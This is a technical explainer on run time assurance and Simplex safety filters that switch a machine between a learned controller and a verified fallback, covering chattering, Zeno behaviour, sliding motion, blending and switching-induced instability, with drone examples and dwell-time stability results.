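# Switching between a capable policy and a safety fallback: oscillation, instability and learned reliance on the override

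## How a capable policy and a fallback share control

Run time assurance is a method for operating a machine with a controller that nobody has verified. That controller runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks each action it proposes. If the next action could lead to harm, a simpler controller that engineers trust takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms among the method's applications.

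Engineers like the method because it reduces what they have to prove. Commercial aviation requires evidence that any failure is no more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers mostly cannot produce that evidence for a large neural network. But if the monitor and the simple controller are sound, the machine stays safe whatever the network proposes, and a team can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

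In one well-documented rescue, the unverified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

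### The parts of the loop

A drone flying straight at a wall can serve as an example. The drone, its motors and the air around it make up what control engineers call the plant. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v toward it. The capable policy is a neural network trained to reach targets quickly. The fallback brakes as hard as the motors allow and then hovers. Ten times a second, a monitor reads the state and the network's proposed action, and a switching rule picks which controller flies the drone. The command that reaches the motors is the executed action. An override is any moment when the executed action differs from the proposed one.

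Terms vary between papers and sometimes conflict. Hobbs and colleagues list "baseline controller" as an alias for the capable policy, while other authors use it for the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues also separate two kinds of fallback. A recovery controller, like the drone's hover, only gets the machine out of danger, while a reversionary controller finishes the job at lower performance. With a hover fallback, the mission stops until the capable policy regains control, so the timing of that switch matters a lot.

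The Simplex architecture is the standard way to combine a capable policy with a fallback. Crenshaw (2008) cites Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes a system that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reduces the switching to two actions: taking control from the capable policy when its proposal may lead to unsafe behaviour, and returning control once the system is safe and stable.

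### When to take control away

Suppose the drone can brake at a = 4 m/s². From speed v it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so at 8 m/s it needs 8 metres. If it is 10 metres from the wall, it can stop in time. At 6 metres it will hit the wall at 4 m/s even at full braking, although it has not yet touched anything or broken any rule.

The states from which the fallback can still prevent the collision form its recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the same braking formula for a ground rover and then define the region in general. Write s for the state, β(s) for the fallback's action there, f(s, a) for the state one time step after action a, and U for the forbidden states. The recoverable region R is the largest set such that

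s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅.

If the fallback takes over anywhere in R, the drone stays in R and never reaches a forbidden state. R depends on the fallback as much as on the drone. A gentler fallback that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop from the same speed, so the override has to start further out.

The fallback also has to start while the drone is still inside R, since it has no guarantee outside R. A drone 8.5 metres from the wall and moving toward it at 8 m/s can still stop with half a metre to spare. If the network outputs full acceleration toward the wall, also 4 m/s², then a tenth of a second later the drone is 7.68 metres away at 8.4 m/s and needs 8.82 metres to stop, so a crash is certain. Phan and colleagues call such an action unrecoverable, and a sound takeover rule must block every such action before it reaches the motors.

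To decide when to override, the monitor can simulate one time step and check whether the result lies in R. It can also compute every state reachable within one step and check whether they all lie in R. A third option is to shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one step and override everywhere outside the smaller region.

Predicting one step ahead is enough only if the model of the machine is accurate. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. In a simulation that used the same equations as their proof, a one-step prediction kept the robot safe. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the monitor must predict when the dynamics include effects missing from the equations. Experiments on the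 physical robot gave a similar prediction horizon.

For a flat wall, the recoverable region is given by a one-line formula. For most machines nobody can write such a formula, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state and checks the resulting path. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, call the formula approach explicit and the simulation approach implicit. The simulation can't run forever, so the path has to end in a state already known to be safe indefinitely, such as a hover. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) uses a hover this way for a simulated quadrotor descending through a narrow slot. The known safe set starts as a small region around the backup hover and grows during the flight.

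Designers can add a buffer to keep an override from coming too late, but the buffer also causes needless interruptions. To set a limit for Auto GCAS, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

### When to give it back

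In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is tolerable for a landing aircraft, but it would leave a drone stopped in front of a wall, unable to finish its delivery. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the capable policy, and require that this rule never hold in a state where the takeover rule could also fire. To avoid frequent switching, they also make the return rule stricter than the absence of danger. In some of their experiments, the monitor simulates the capable policy for a number of steps and returns control only if no takeover would follow. For their rover, it returns control once the state is far enough from the takeover boundary.

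Latched designs differ from unlatched ones in that they store the fact that an override is under way. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if control returns to the capable policy as soon as the condition that triggered the override has cleared. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time, a particular configuration of the machine, or a human operator's approval. Auto GCAS latches briefly, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. A single system can use both kinds. In the docking design of Dunlap and colleagues, an unlatched "Plan B" filter handles routine interventions, and a latched "Plan C" takes over for longer when a fault undermines Plan B or an operator wants time to investigate.

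### Switching outright or correcting slightly

Simplex replaces the proposed action wholesale. Many newer safety filters change it as little as they can. Dunlap and colleagues set the two side by side. With u_des for the proposed action and u_b for the fallback's, the switching filter executes

u = u_des if the predicted next state is safe, and u = u_b otherwise,

while the optimisation filter executes

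u = the action closest to u_des that satisfies every safety constraint.

If the network outputs a full-speed command, the switching filter brakes hard, while the optimisation filter may only reduce the throttle.

The constraint usually comes from a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter admits only actions for which

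dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall quickly. The closer the drone gets, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge itself h may not fall at all. A predictive filter swaps this condition for a plan: it searches for the action closest to the proposed one after which some safe trajectory still leads to a place where the drone can stay.

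The two families overlap in practice. In *FastBridge*, Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026) flew a real quadrotor with a filter that makes small barrier corrections and simulates a backup policy during flight. The backup policy can take over when the motors' limits leave the optimisation with no feasible solution. They also found a flaw in simpler filters, which assume that the drone delivers any commanded acceleration at once. A real drone has to tilt first, so its motion can differ from the command that the filter certified as safe.

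Researchers disagree on how smooth the small corrections are. Hobbs and colleagues say optimisation filters produce smooth output, whereas Jäger and colleagues (2026) list chattering (rapid back-and-forth at a boundary) as a drawback of barrier filters. They also cover blending, which mixes the two controllers' actions in proportions that change as danger nears. Blending is smoother than a switch, but opposed commands can cancel, so a drone stays in place if its network pushes it forward exactly as hard as its fallback pushes it back.

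### Switched and hybrid systems

To analyse any of this, engineers need a model that contains both controllers and the switch. A switched system is a set of motion laws with a signal q that selects among them:

dx/dt = f_q(x).

For the drone, q = 1 means that the capable policy flies and q = 0 means that the fallback does. A hybrid system goes further and writes the switching rule into the model. In the notation that Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, apply to this problem,

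dx/dt = f(x) while x ∈ C, and x⁺ = g(x) when x ∈ D.

C is the flow set, where the state moves continuously, and the flow map f gives the direction of motion. D is the jump set, where the state may change instantly, and the jump map g gives the new value x⁺. The state x now includes the drone's position, its speed and q. A jump changes q to 1 − q and leaves position and speed unchanged. The jump set contains the takeover states with q = 1 and the return states with q = 0, so it fully defines the switching policy.

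An equilibrium is a state x* from which the system does not move, so f(x*) = 0. The hover is one. It is stable if the drone stays near it after a small push. Formally, for every distance ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

|x(0) − x*| < δ ⇒ |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

If the drone also drifts back to x* as time goes on, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The usual way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and always falling:

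dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for x ≠ x*.

An example from Hobbs and colleagues can be applied to the hovering drone. Let x₁ be the drone's offset from the hover point and x₂ its velocity, and let the fallback command an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, which acts like a spring with a damper. Their energy-like function is V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Its derivative along the motion is dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative except when the drone is at rest at the hover point. V therefore decreases until the drone comes to rest there. Once inside the region V ≤ 1, the drone can never leave, because V would have to increase.

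### Safe but not settled

That last step turns a stability proof into a safety proof, provided the region V ≤ 1 contains no forbidden state. Hobbs and colleagues describe stability as a stronger condition than invariance, the property of never leaving a set. The region must still exclude forbidden states because a robot can converge on its path and still swing into an obstacle on the way, as Jäger and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. They also call stability necessary for safety. That makes sense for a fallback whose job is to bring the system to rest, but it is false if safety only means never hitting the wall. A drone that moves back and forth forever between two and five metres from the wall is safe in that sense, even though it never settles.

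Most guarantees for overrides are of this limited kind. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) guarantees much less about performance than about safety. It proves that the drone never enters the padded zone around an obstacle if it starts in a suitable state and the optimisation always has a solution. For performance, it proves only that the tracking error stays below a multiple of the filter's largest correction. The error goes to zero if the filter stops intervening after some finite time, but no theorem in the analysis establishes that it will stop. In simulation, the filtered drone stayed out of the padded zone, with a closest approach of 0.000 to 0.001 metres from its edge, while the unfiltered drone went about 1.5 metres into it.

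The gap is widest for the return rule. Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of return rule does not affect safety. The same safety proof therefore covers a rule that hands control back at the first opportunity, and may take it away again a tenth of a second later, as well as a rule that leaves the drone hovering permanently. Distinguishing between them requires a separate argument about switching and progress.

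Wintz and Sanfelice give a separate argument about switching, and an example shows why it is needed. The example system meets every assumption of their safety theorem. One coordinate, z₁, grows exponentially. The other rises at speed 1 under one controller and falls at speed 1 under the other, and control switches when it reaches 0 or exp(−z₁²). These two thresholds are 0.37 apart when z₁ is 1, but only about 0.0001 apart when z₁ is 3. As the distance shrinks, the time between switches also shrinks toward zero.

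A drone in a room cannot fly off to infinity, and there is a proof that some positive minimum time separates the switches when the trajectory is bounded. But that minimum depends on the trajectory and may be shorter than one tick of the processor that does the switching.

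## Rapid switching at the override boundary

Suppose the network flying the drone has a target on the far side of the wall. It commands the drone forward until the monitor hands control to the fallback, which backs the drone away. A moment later the state is safe again and control returns to the network. The target has not moved and the state is almost the same, so the network commands the drone forward again. This loop can occur even when both controllers work as intended. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes it as the origin of chattering.

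### A zigzag worked by hand

A simple model treats the drone as a point on a line, with the controller setting its velocity directly. Its position x is measured from the takeover boundary, negative on the safe side and positive on the side nearer the wall. The network always commands +1 m/s and the fallback always commands −1 m/s. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor checks x and selects the fallback if x ≥ 0 and the network otherwise.

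The drone covers 5 cm between samples. If it starts at −2 cm, the network carries it to +3 cm, the fallback carries it back to −2 cm, and so on forever. It zigzags over 5 cm ten times a second. Sampling twice as often halves the swing and doubles the frequency.

Delay does more damage. Let the monitor watch x continuously, but let each new command take 0.2 seconds to reach the motors. The drone crosses the boundary at 1 m/s and travels another 0.2 m before the fallback takes effect. On the way back it overshoots by 0.2 m on the other side. The swing is now 0.4 m and a full loop takes 0.8 seconds. Wherever the drone starts, it ends up in this same loop, so the loop is a limit cycle, and faster sampling does nothing to shrink it. With speed v₁ toward the wall, speed v₀ away from it and a delay τ,

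overshoot toward the wall = v₁τ, and swing = (v₁ + v₀)τ.

The designer must therefore put the takeover boundary at least v₁τ in front of any line the drone should never pass.

Systems with two switching conditions behave similarly. *Jitter in Dynamical Systems with Intersecting Discontinuity Surfaces* (2016) reports that their trajectories typically settle into a periodic loop when there is a delay. Such a system can have more than one loop, so its long-run motion can depend on where it started.

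### Infinitely fast switching

As the sampling interval shrinks to zero, the swing disappears. The drone sits on the boundary while the controllers alternate infinitely fast, and an ordinary differential equation cannot describe that. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) shows why with the same one-dimensional example. Suppose the velocity is −1 for x > 0 and +1 for x ≤ 0, and the drone starts at x = 0. Its velocity there is +1, so x must be positive an instant later, but the velocity for positive x is −1. No curve with a continuous velocity satisfies both conditions.

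The mathematician Aleksei Filippov got around this by allowing, at the boundary, any weighted average of the velocities on its two sides. Write f₁ for the motion under the capable policy and f₀ for the motion under the fallback. On the boundary,

dx/dt = λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₀, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1,

where λ takes the value that keeps the state on the boundary. Engineers call this sliding motion, and λ is the share of time for which the capable policy is in charge. With speeds of +1 and −1, that share is one half. If the fallback retreats at only 0.5 m/s, then λ − 0.5(1 − λ) = 0, so λ = 1/3. The sampled drone already shows this ratio, since it takes one step of 5 cm forward and then two steps of 2.5 cm back.

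The term "sliding" is easier to understand when the drone can also move sideways. Suppose the network flies toward the wall at 1 m/s and along it at 0.6 m/s, while the fallback backs straight away at 0.5 m/s. The forward and backward motions cancel, and the drone slides along the boundary at 0.2 m/s, a third of the network's sideways speed, though neither controller commands that motion.

This kind of sliding happens only when the capable policy steers the drone outward at the boundary and the fallback steers it back inward. If the capable policy turns away by itself, no override occurs. If the fallback also steers outward, the drone crosses the boundary, which means the fallback was unsound.

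Cortés gives a physical example that supports Filippov's definition. A brick sliding down a rough ramp comes to rest and stays there. The usual friction equation has no ordinary solution in which this happens, because friction changes sign abruptly at zero speed. In the Filippov solution, the brick does stop if the friction coefficient exceeds the tangent of the ramp's angle.

A real switch only approximates the average motion. *Two regularizations of the grazing-sliding bifurcation giving non equivalent dynamics* (2021) compares a smoothed switch with one that uses two separate thresholds (hysteresis). In ordinary sliding, the smoothed version follows the Filippov motion closely and smoothly, while the two-threshold version stays close to it but chatters. Near the point where a repeating orbit first touches the sliding region, however, the two-threshold version can become chaotic. Analysing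 the average can therefore miss behaviour that the switching rule produces.

### Zeno behaviour

Infinitely fast switching is also called Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many events into a finite time. *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (2015) defines a run as Zeno if it has infinitely many intervals between successive switches and the sum of those intervals is finite.

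The textbook example is a ball that keeps a fraction c of its speed at each bounce. If it first hits the floor after a time t₁, it completes all of its infinitely many bounces by

t₁(1 + c)/(1 − c),

as *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) calculates. With t₁ = 1 second and c = 0.5, the intervals last 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … seconds and add up to 3.

Each of those intervals has a positive length, whereas ideal sliding has no intervals because the switching is infinitely fast from the moment the state reaches the boundary. Ideal sliding can also go on for hours. Sampled chattering is milder still, since a drone whose monitor acts every 0.05 seconds can change controllers at most twenty times a second.

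With the shrinking thresholds of Wintz and Sanfelice, the system switches faster and faster without limit, but it is not Zeno. At any finite time, z₁ is finite, so the thresholds are still some distance apart and only finitely many switches have occurred.

Papers define "chattering" differently. *Robust Simulation for Hybrid Systems* (Aljarbouh and Caillaud, 2015) defines it as infinitely many switches in finite time. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) defines it as frequent but finite jumps. Only the second kind can happen on a digital processor. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) uses "chattering Zeno" for infinitely many changes at a single instant, and plain "Zeno" for the bouncing ball.

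No physical drone will complete infinitely many switches, so Zeno behaviour is mainly a problem for the analysis. If a model's solution ends after three seconds, a theorem that guarantees the drone's safety for as long as the solution lasts covers only those three seconds. Zeno behaviour also affects simulations. Aljarbouh and Caillaud explain that a program that tries to compute every switch appears to come to a halt.

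They trace the problem to equal thresholds for switching in both directions. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) gives the same diagnosis and puts a gap between the thresholds. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) describes another known remedy, which is to delay each switch by a small time ε. The delay makes the model well behaved, but at a sliding boundary it produces the limit cycle calculated above, with a swing proportional to ε.

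### How chattering can break the safety guarantee

A zigzag of 5 cm does no harm if the safety margin is wider than that, and one might conclude that chattering only wastes energy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that it can undermine the safety guarantee itself. A predictive filter certifies an action with a model f̄ of the machine and a bound on the model's error:

x_{k+1} = f̄(x_k, u_k) + w_k, with |w_k| ≤ w_max.

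Engineers estimate w_max from recorded runs, so the bound covers commands like those in the runs. A command that reverses many times a second can bring out effects that barely showed up in the recordings, such as the delay while a drone tilts or vibration in its frame. If the error then exceeds w_max, the filter may approve an action that takes the drone across the safety boundary.

Their own flights do not demonstrate this risk, since the filtered drone chattered without coming close to its limits. The claim about hardware wear is easier to accept. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance among the hazards for ground vehicles and walking robots.

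Filtered drones have left their safe sets in practice, though, through a related fault that comes from sampling. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…*, flew a 33-gram Crazyflie quadrotor with a filter meant to keep it off the floor. With z for height and v for vertical speed, their barrier function was

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v².

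Its rate of change is

dh/dt = −2.62(z − 1.125)v − 8v·(dv/dt).

The motors affect h only through the last term, which vanishes at v = 0. Every thrust then satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter passes whatever the capable policy proposes. In continuous time this lasts only an instant, but a sampled filter holds the approved thrust until the next sample, by which time the drone may need a large correction. That correction brings v back toward zero, where the filter again accepts any thrust.

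In a simulation with a similar barrier function, the proposed command was a constant −0.1. The executed command swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set even though the filter ran a thousand times a second. On the real drone, the proposed command was a constant reduction in thrust equal to 5% of the drone's weight. The filter turned this into rapid swings between −14% and +37% of the weight, and the drone left the safe set.

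Brunke and colleagues tested three fixes. The first adds a term to the filter's objective that pulls the executed action toward a safe backup action, more strongly as the motors lose influence on h. On the real drone, this narrowed the swings to between −0.16% and +2% of the weight, and the drone stayed inside the safe set. The second rotates the safe set so that the troublesome states lie where the proposed command is harmless, which eliminated the chattering. The third replaces the ellipse with five straight-line constraints, on which the motors never lose influence. This also stopped the chattering, but it excluded much of the original safe set, and the drone still briefly left the smaller one.

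All three repairs require someone to notice the problem first. A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), offers a more systematic repair that combines several barrier functions so that the filter never becomes inactive. It also derives an upper limit on the sampling interval that keeps the system safe.

### Minimising more than the next correction

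A predictive filter can chatter even with an accurate model and no gap in its constraints. At each step it plans H safe actions that end in a region where a known controller can hold the machine, executes the first and then plans again. The standard filter chooses the sequence that minimises

|π(x_k) − u₀|²,

where π(x_k) is the capable policy's proposed action and u₀ is the first action of the plan. The cost of later corrections does not enter. The filter therefore leaves the capable policy alone until the last possible moment, makes a large correction, and lets the policy resume at the next step.

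Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add the later corrections to the objective:

Σ 0.85ʲ |π(x_{k+j}) − u_j|², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1.

With M = 1 this is the standard filter. With a larger M, the filter starts correcting earlier if that avoids a violent correction later. The filter estimates what the policy will propose at future states by running the policy on a model of the machine. This works with a neural network but not with a human pilot, whom the filter cannot query about hypothetical states.

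The safety guarantee still holds because the constraints stay the same. If the filter has a valid plan now, it can form a valid plan for the next step by dropping the first action and appending one from the controller for the final region. This reasoning does not depend on the objective, so the designer can change the objective freely.

Earlier papers had described chattering only in words, so the team also proposed ways to measure it. Their main metric takes the change in the executed action at each step, divides it by the length of the step δt, and combines the results:

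√( Σ |(u_k − u_{k−1})/δt|² ).

A constant command scores zero. In the hand-worked zigzag, every change is 2 m/s in 0.05 seconds, or 40 m/s², so a run with n changes scores 40√n. The score grows with the length of the run and the sampling rate, so scores are only comparable between runs with the same length and sampling rate. The team also recorded the largest single correction, the combined size of all corrections, and the number of steps where the correction exceeded a 10% tolerance.

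They first tested the filter on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with one classical controller and two learned ones. They chose starting points from which the unfiltered controllers broke the limits at least five times. Longer horizons cut the input-rate score by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The filter's model was very accurate here, so model error cannot explain why the standard version chattered. Planning took about 60% more time with M = 10 than with M = 1.

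For the physical test, a classical controller told a Crazyflie to follow a path swinging 1.5 m to each side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m. The filter also limited its speed to 0.5 m/s. Each filter flew five times, with these average results:

| Filter | Input-rate score | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One-step (M = 1) | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
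| One-step with a penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Multi-step, M = 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Multi-step, M = 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Multi-step, M = 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

Near the boundary, the drone's back-and-forth motion shrank from 16.3 cm peak to peak with the one-step filter to 3.6 cm with M = 10. However, the M = 10 filter overrode the controller on 39% of steps, compared with 15% for the one-step filter (last column). Ranking these filters by how rarely they intervene would therefore favor the one that chatters most.

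The filter with a penalty on input changes comes from work on miniature race cars. It smooths the command even when the system is far from any limit. When the simulated cart followed a fast but safe path, this filter pulled it well off course, while the one-step and multi-step filters did not interfere. This is a serious drawback because the method is meant to interfere only with unsafe actions.

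Later work also reduces chattering by changing how the policy is trained. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a drone controller with the filter in place and penalised it for each correction. On a real Crazyflie, its input-rate score (lower is smoother) was 154, compared with 237 for a controller trained with neither filter nor penalty. But a controller trained without the filter, and penalised only for breaking the limits, scored 144. Training with the filter was therefore not necessary for smooth flight in this test, although it made violations during training much rarer.

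Sensor noise can also make a safety filter chatter. *The Space-Time Transform* addresses this with a barrier function that uses past states, which cut chattering by more than 99% while staying safe in every run. The same tests show that less chattering does not always mean more safety. Putting a noise filter in front of the barrier condition removed the control input from that condition, so the safety filter could no longer steer the system. Chattering fell to zero, but the system ended up an average of 176 m beyond the boundary.

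### Disturbances and gradual blending

A decade before the multi-step filter, Kaynama and colleagues analysed how wind and other disturbances can make a safety-preserving controller chatter. Their fallback takes over at the edge of a precomputed safe set and chooses the best action against the worst disturbance within known bounds. If that disturbance occurs, the state moves along the edge and the fallback keeps control. A weaker disturbance lets the state drift inward, so the capable policy regains control and pushes it outward again.

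The braking drone shows the effect in numbers. Suppose its motors can brake at 4.4 m/s², and the strongest tailwind takes away 0.4 m/s² of that, so the designer computes the recoverable region for 4 m/s². The spare distance is s = d − v²/8, and it changes at the rate

ds/dt = −v − (v/4)·(dv/dt).

In the strongest tailwind, full braking gives dv/dt = −4 and ds/dt = 0, so the drone follows the boundary without switching until it stops. In still air, full braking gives dv/dt = −4.4 and ds/dt = 0.1v, so the state drifts back inside the boundary and the network regains control. If the network then accelerates the drone toward the wall at 4 m/s², ds/dt = −2v and the next override follows almost immediately.

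In Filippov's average, the network is in control 1/21 of the time, so the average acceleration is (1/21)·4 − (20/21)·4.4 = −4 m/s². The drone therefore brakes in calm air at the same average rate as it would in the worst wind, but it does so by alternating hard braking with short bursts of full throttle.

Intermittent gusts can make the controller switch as fast as the wind changes. Rounding errors can have the same effect even without wind, by moving the computed state back and forth across the boundary. A minimum time between switches is a common remedy, but Kaynama and colleagues found that it would not preserve safety in their design.

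They blend the two actions instead. Let φ measure how close the state is to the edge, from 0 at the centre of the safe set to 1 at the edge, and let blending begin at φ₀. The executed action is

u = (1 − b)·u_perf + b·u_safe,

where u_perf comes from the capable policy and u_safe from the fallback. The weight b is 0 below φ₀, rises in a straight line as (φ − φ₀)/(1 − φ₀), and reaches 1 at the edge. With φ₀ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95, each controller contributes half. The action no longer jumps at the edge, because the safe action has already taken over completely by then. Blending does not weaken the safety proof either, since the proof allows any action inside the set.

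For the one-dimensional drone with speeds of +1 and −0.5 m/s, the blended speed is (1 − b) − 0.5b. It reaches zero at b = 2/3, where the capable policy contributes one third of the command, the same share as in Filippov's average. Blending computes this average directly, so the motors no longer have to produce it by rapid switching. With φ₀ = 0.9, the drone comes to rest at φ ≈ 0.97.

Kaynama and colleagues call the method a heuristic, and their evidence for it is thin. A two-dimensional example without blending stayed safe but chattered. They applied blending with φ₀ = 0.9 to a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. A standard controller alone broke the flight limits after 1.8 seconds, while the blended system stayed within them for the full two-second test. They did not show the quadrotor with an unblended switch, so the test does not measure how much chattering the blending removed.

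Blending also needs enough room to work when commands arrive late. Return to speeds of +1 and −1 m/s and a delay of 0.2 seconds, and let the speed change evenly from one to the other across a zone of width D. If y is the distance from the point where the two commands cancel, then

dy/dt = −(2/D)·y(t − 0.2).

By a standard result for delayed feedback, y settles to zero only if (2/D)·0.2 < π/2, which requires D to be more than about 0.25 m. The drone keeps oscillating in a narrower zone, even though the command never jumps.

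## Instability from alternating two stable controllers

Chattering mostly keeps a system near the override boundary. Switching can also drive a system further and further from its target with only two switches per cycle, even if either controller alone would bring the system to rest.

Kloos and Majumdar (2013), in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, give a clean example. In their setting, engineers have an old controller they trust and a new one that performs better but might break a safety rule. The old one serves as the fallback and the new one as the capable policy. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and both controllers aim for (0, 0). Under the fallback,

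dx₁/dt = −0.01x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.01x₂,

and under the capable policy,

dx₁/dt = −0.01x₁ + 2x₂, dx₂/dt = −0.5x₁ − 0.01x₂.

Both controllers move the state clockwise around the target, completing a turn every 2π ≈ 6.28 time units and bringing the state about 6% closer each turn. The fallback's path is nearly a circle, while the capable policy's is nearly an ellipse twice as wide as it is high.

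### One turn worked by hand

The state starts at (2, 0), and the fallback runs for a quarter of a turn. If we ignore the slow shrinkage at first, the state moves along a circle to (0, −2). The capable policy then runs for the other three quarters and carries the state along a wider ellipse through (−4, 0) and (0, 2) to (4, 0). Over the whole turn, the shrinkage multiplies the result by exp(−0.02π) ≈ 0.94, so the state ends at about (3.76, 0).

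Each turn of this schedule therefore multiplies the distance from the target by 2·exp(−0.02π) ≈ 1.88. After ten turns, the state is more than 500 times as far away as at the start. Either controller alone would have roughly halved the distance in that time.

The reason becomes clear when each quarter is taken separately. These are the factors by which each controller changes the distance, again without the shrinkage:

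| Quarter of the turn | Fallback | Capable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive x₁ axis to negative x₂ axis | 1 | ½ |
| Negative x₂ axis to negative x₁ axis | 1 | 2 |
| Negative x₁ axis to positive x₂ axis | 1 | ½ |
| Positive x₂ axis to positive x₁ axis | 1 | 2 |

On its own, the capable policy doubles the distance twice and halves it twice. The fallback keeps the distance the same during its quarter, but it replaces a quarter in which the capable policy would have halved the distance, so one of the doublings is not cancelled.

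If the override comes a quarter of a turn later, it replaces a doubling instead, and the distance shrinks to 0.47 of its previous value each turn. The controllers, the number of switches and the time each controller runs are the same as before, and only the timing differs.

A safety filter takes over at a fixed boundary in the state space, so a system whose state is circling can reach that boundary at the same point in every cycle. This makes a run of badly timed overrides much more likely than it would be if overrides happened at random.

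In the simulation by Kloos and Majumdar, a monitor checks the state every π/4 time units, or eight times per turn. It must hand control to the fallback before the state crosses the positive x₁ axis and otherwise lets the capable policy run. This rule satisfies the safety requirement and leaves the capable policy in control 75.4% of the time. But the state grows into the hundreds within 500 time units, whereas it stays within 10 under either controller alone. The growth is slower than in the hand-worked schedule because the sampled overrides don't line up exactly with the quarter where they amplify the state most.

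### One Lyapunov function for each controller

Each controller in the example has its own Lyapunov function:

V₀ = x₁² + x₂² for the fallback, V₁ = x₁² + 4x₂² for the capable policy.

Each one falls steadily while its own controller is in charge, with dV/dt = −0.02V. Under the capable policy, however,

dV₀/dt = −0.02V₀ + 3x₁x₂,

so V₀ rises through most of the two quarters in which x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. A cleverer choice of function can't fix this. If some energy-like function always fell under both controllers, it would fall under every schedule, and the state could not have diverged.

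*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced multiple Lyapunov functions for such cases. V₀ applies while the fallback is in control, and V₁ applies while the capable policy is. The value falls between switches and may jump up at a switch, when one function replaces the other. The system is stable if the falls outweigh the jumps.

To compare them, we bound the jumps by a number μ such that V₁ ≤ μV₀ and V₀ ≤ μV₁ at every state. V₁ can be as much as four times V₀, while V₀ never exceeds V₁, so μ = 4. This allows for a fourfold jump in both directions, although only a switch from V₀ to V₁ can produce one. Doubling V₀ gives an equally valid Lyapunov function and limits the jump in each direction to a factor of 2, so μ = 2.

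### The average dwell-time theorem

The remaining ingredient is a limit on how often the system switches. A dwell time τ is the minimum time between one switch and the next. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed this to a limit on the number of switches N in any interval:

N ≤ N₀ + (length of the interval)/τ.

τ is the average dwell time and N₀ is the chatter bound. With N₀ = 1, the rule is the same as an ordinary dwell time. A larger N₀ allows some switches in quick succession, such as those into and out of a short override, as long as slower switching at other times offsets them.

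The rule works like a counter that starts no higher than N₀ and fills at a rate of at most 1/τ. Each switch uses up one unit, and no switch may happen while less than one unit is left. *Omega-limit sets and robust stability for switched systems with distinct equilibria* (Baradaran and Teel, 2020) builds such a counter into a hybrid system, alongside the state and the label of the active controller.

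The theorem now takes only a few lines. Let λ be the rate at which each Lyapunov function falls under its own controller, 0.02 in the example. Over a time t without switches, V shrinks at least by the factor exp(−λt). Each switch multiplies it by at most μ. After N switches,

V(t) ≤ μᴺ · exp(−λt) · V(0).

Inserting the limit on N gives

V(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) · exp((ln μ/τ − λ)t) · V(0).

The exponent is negative, and V goes to zero, if

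τ > ln μ/λ.

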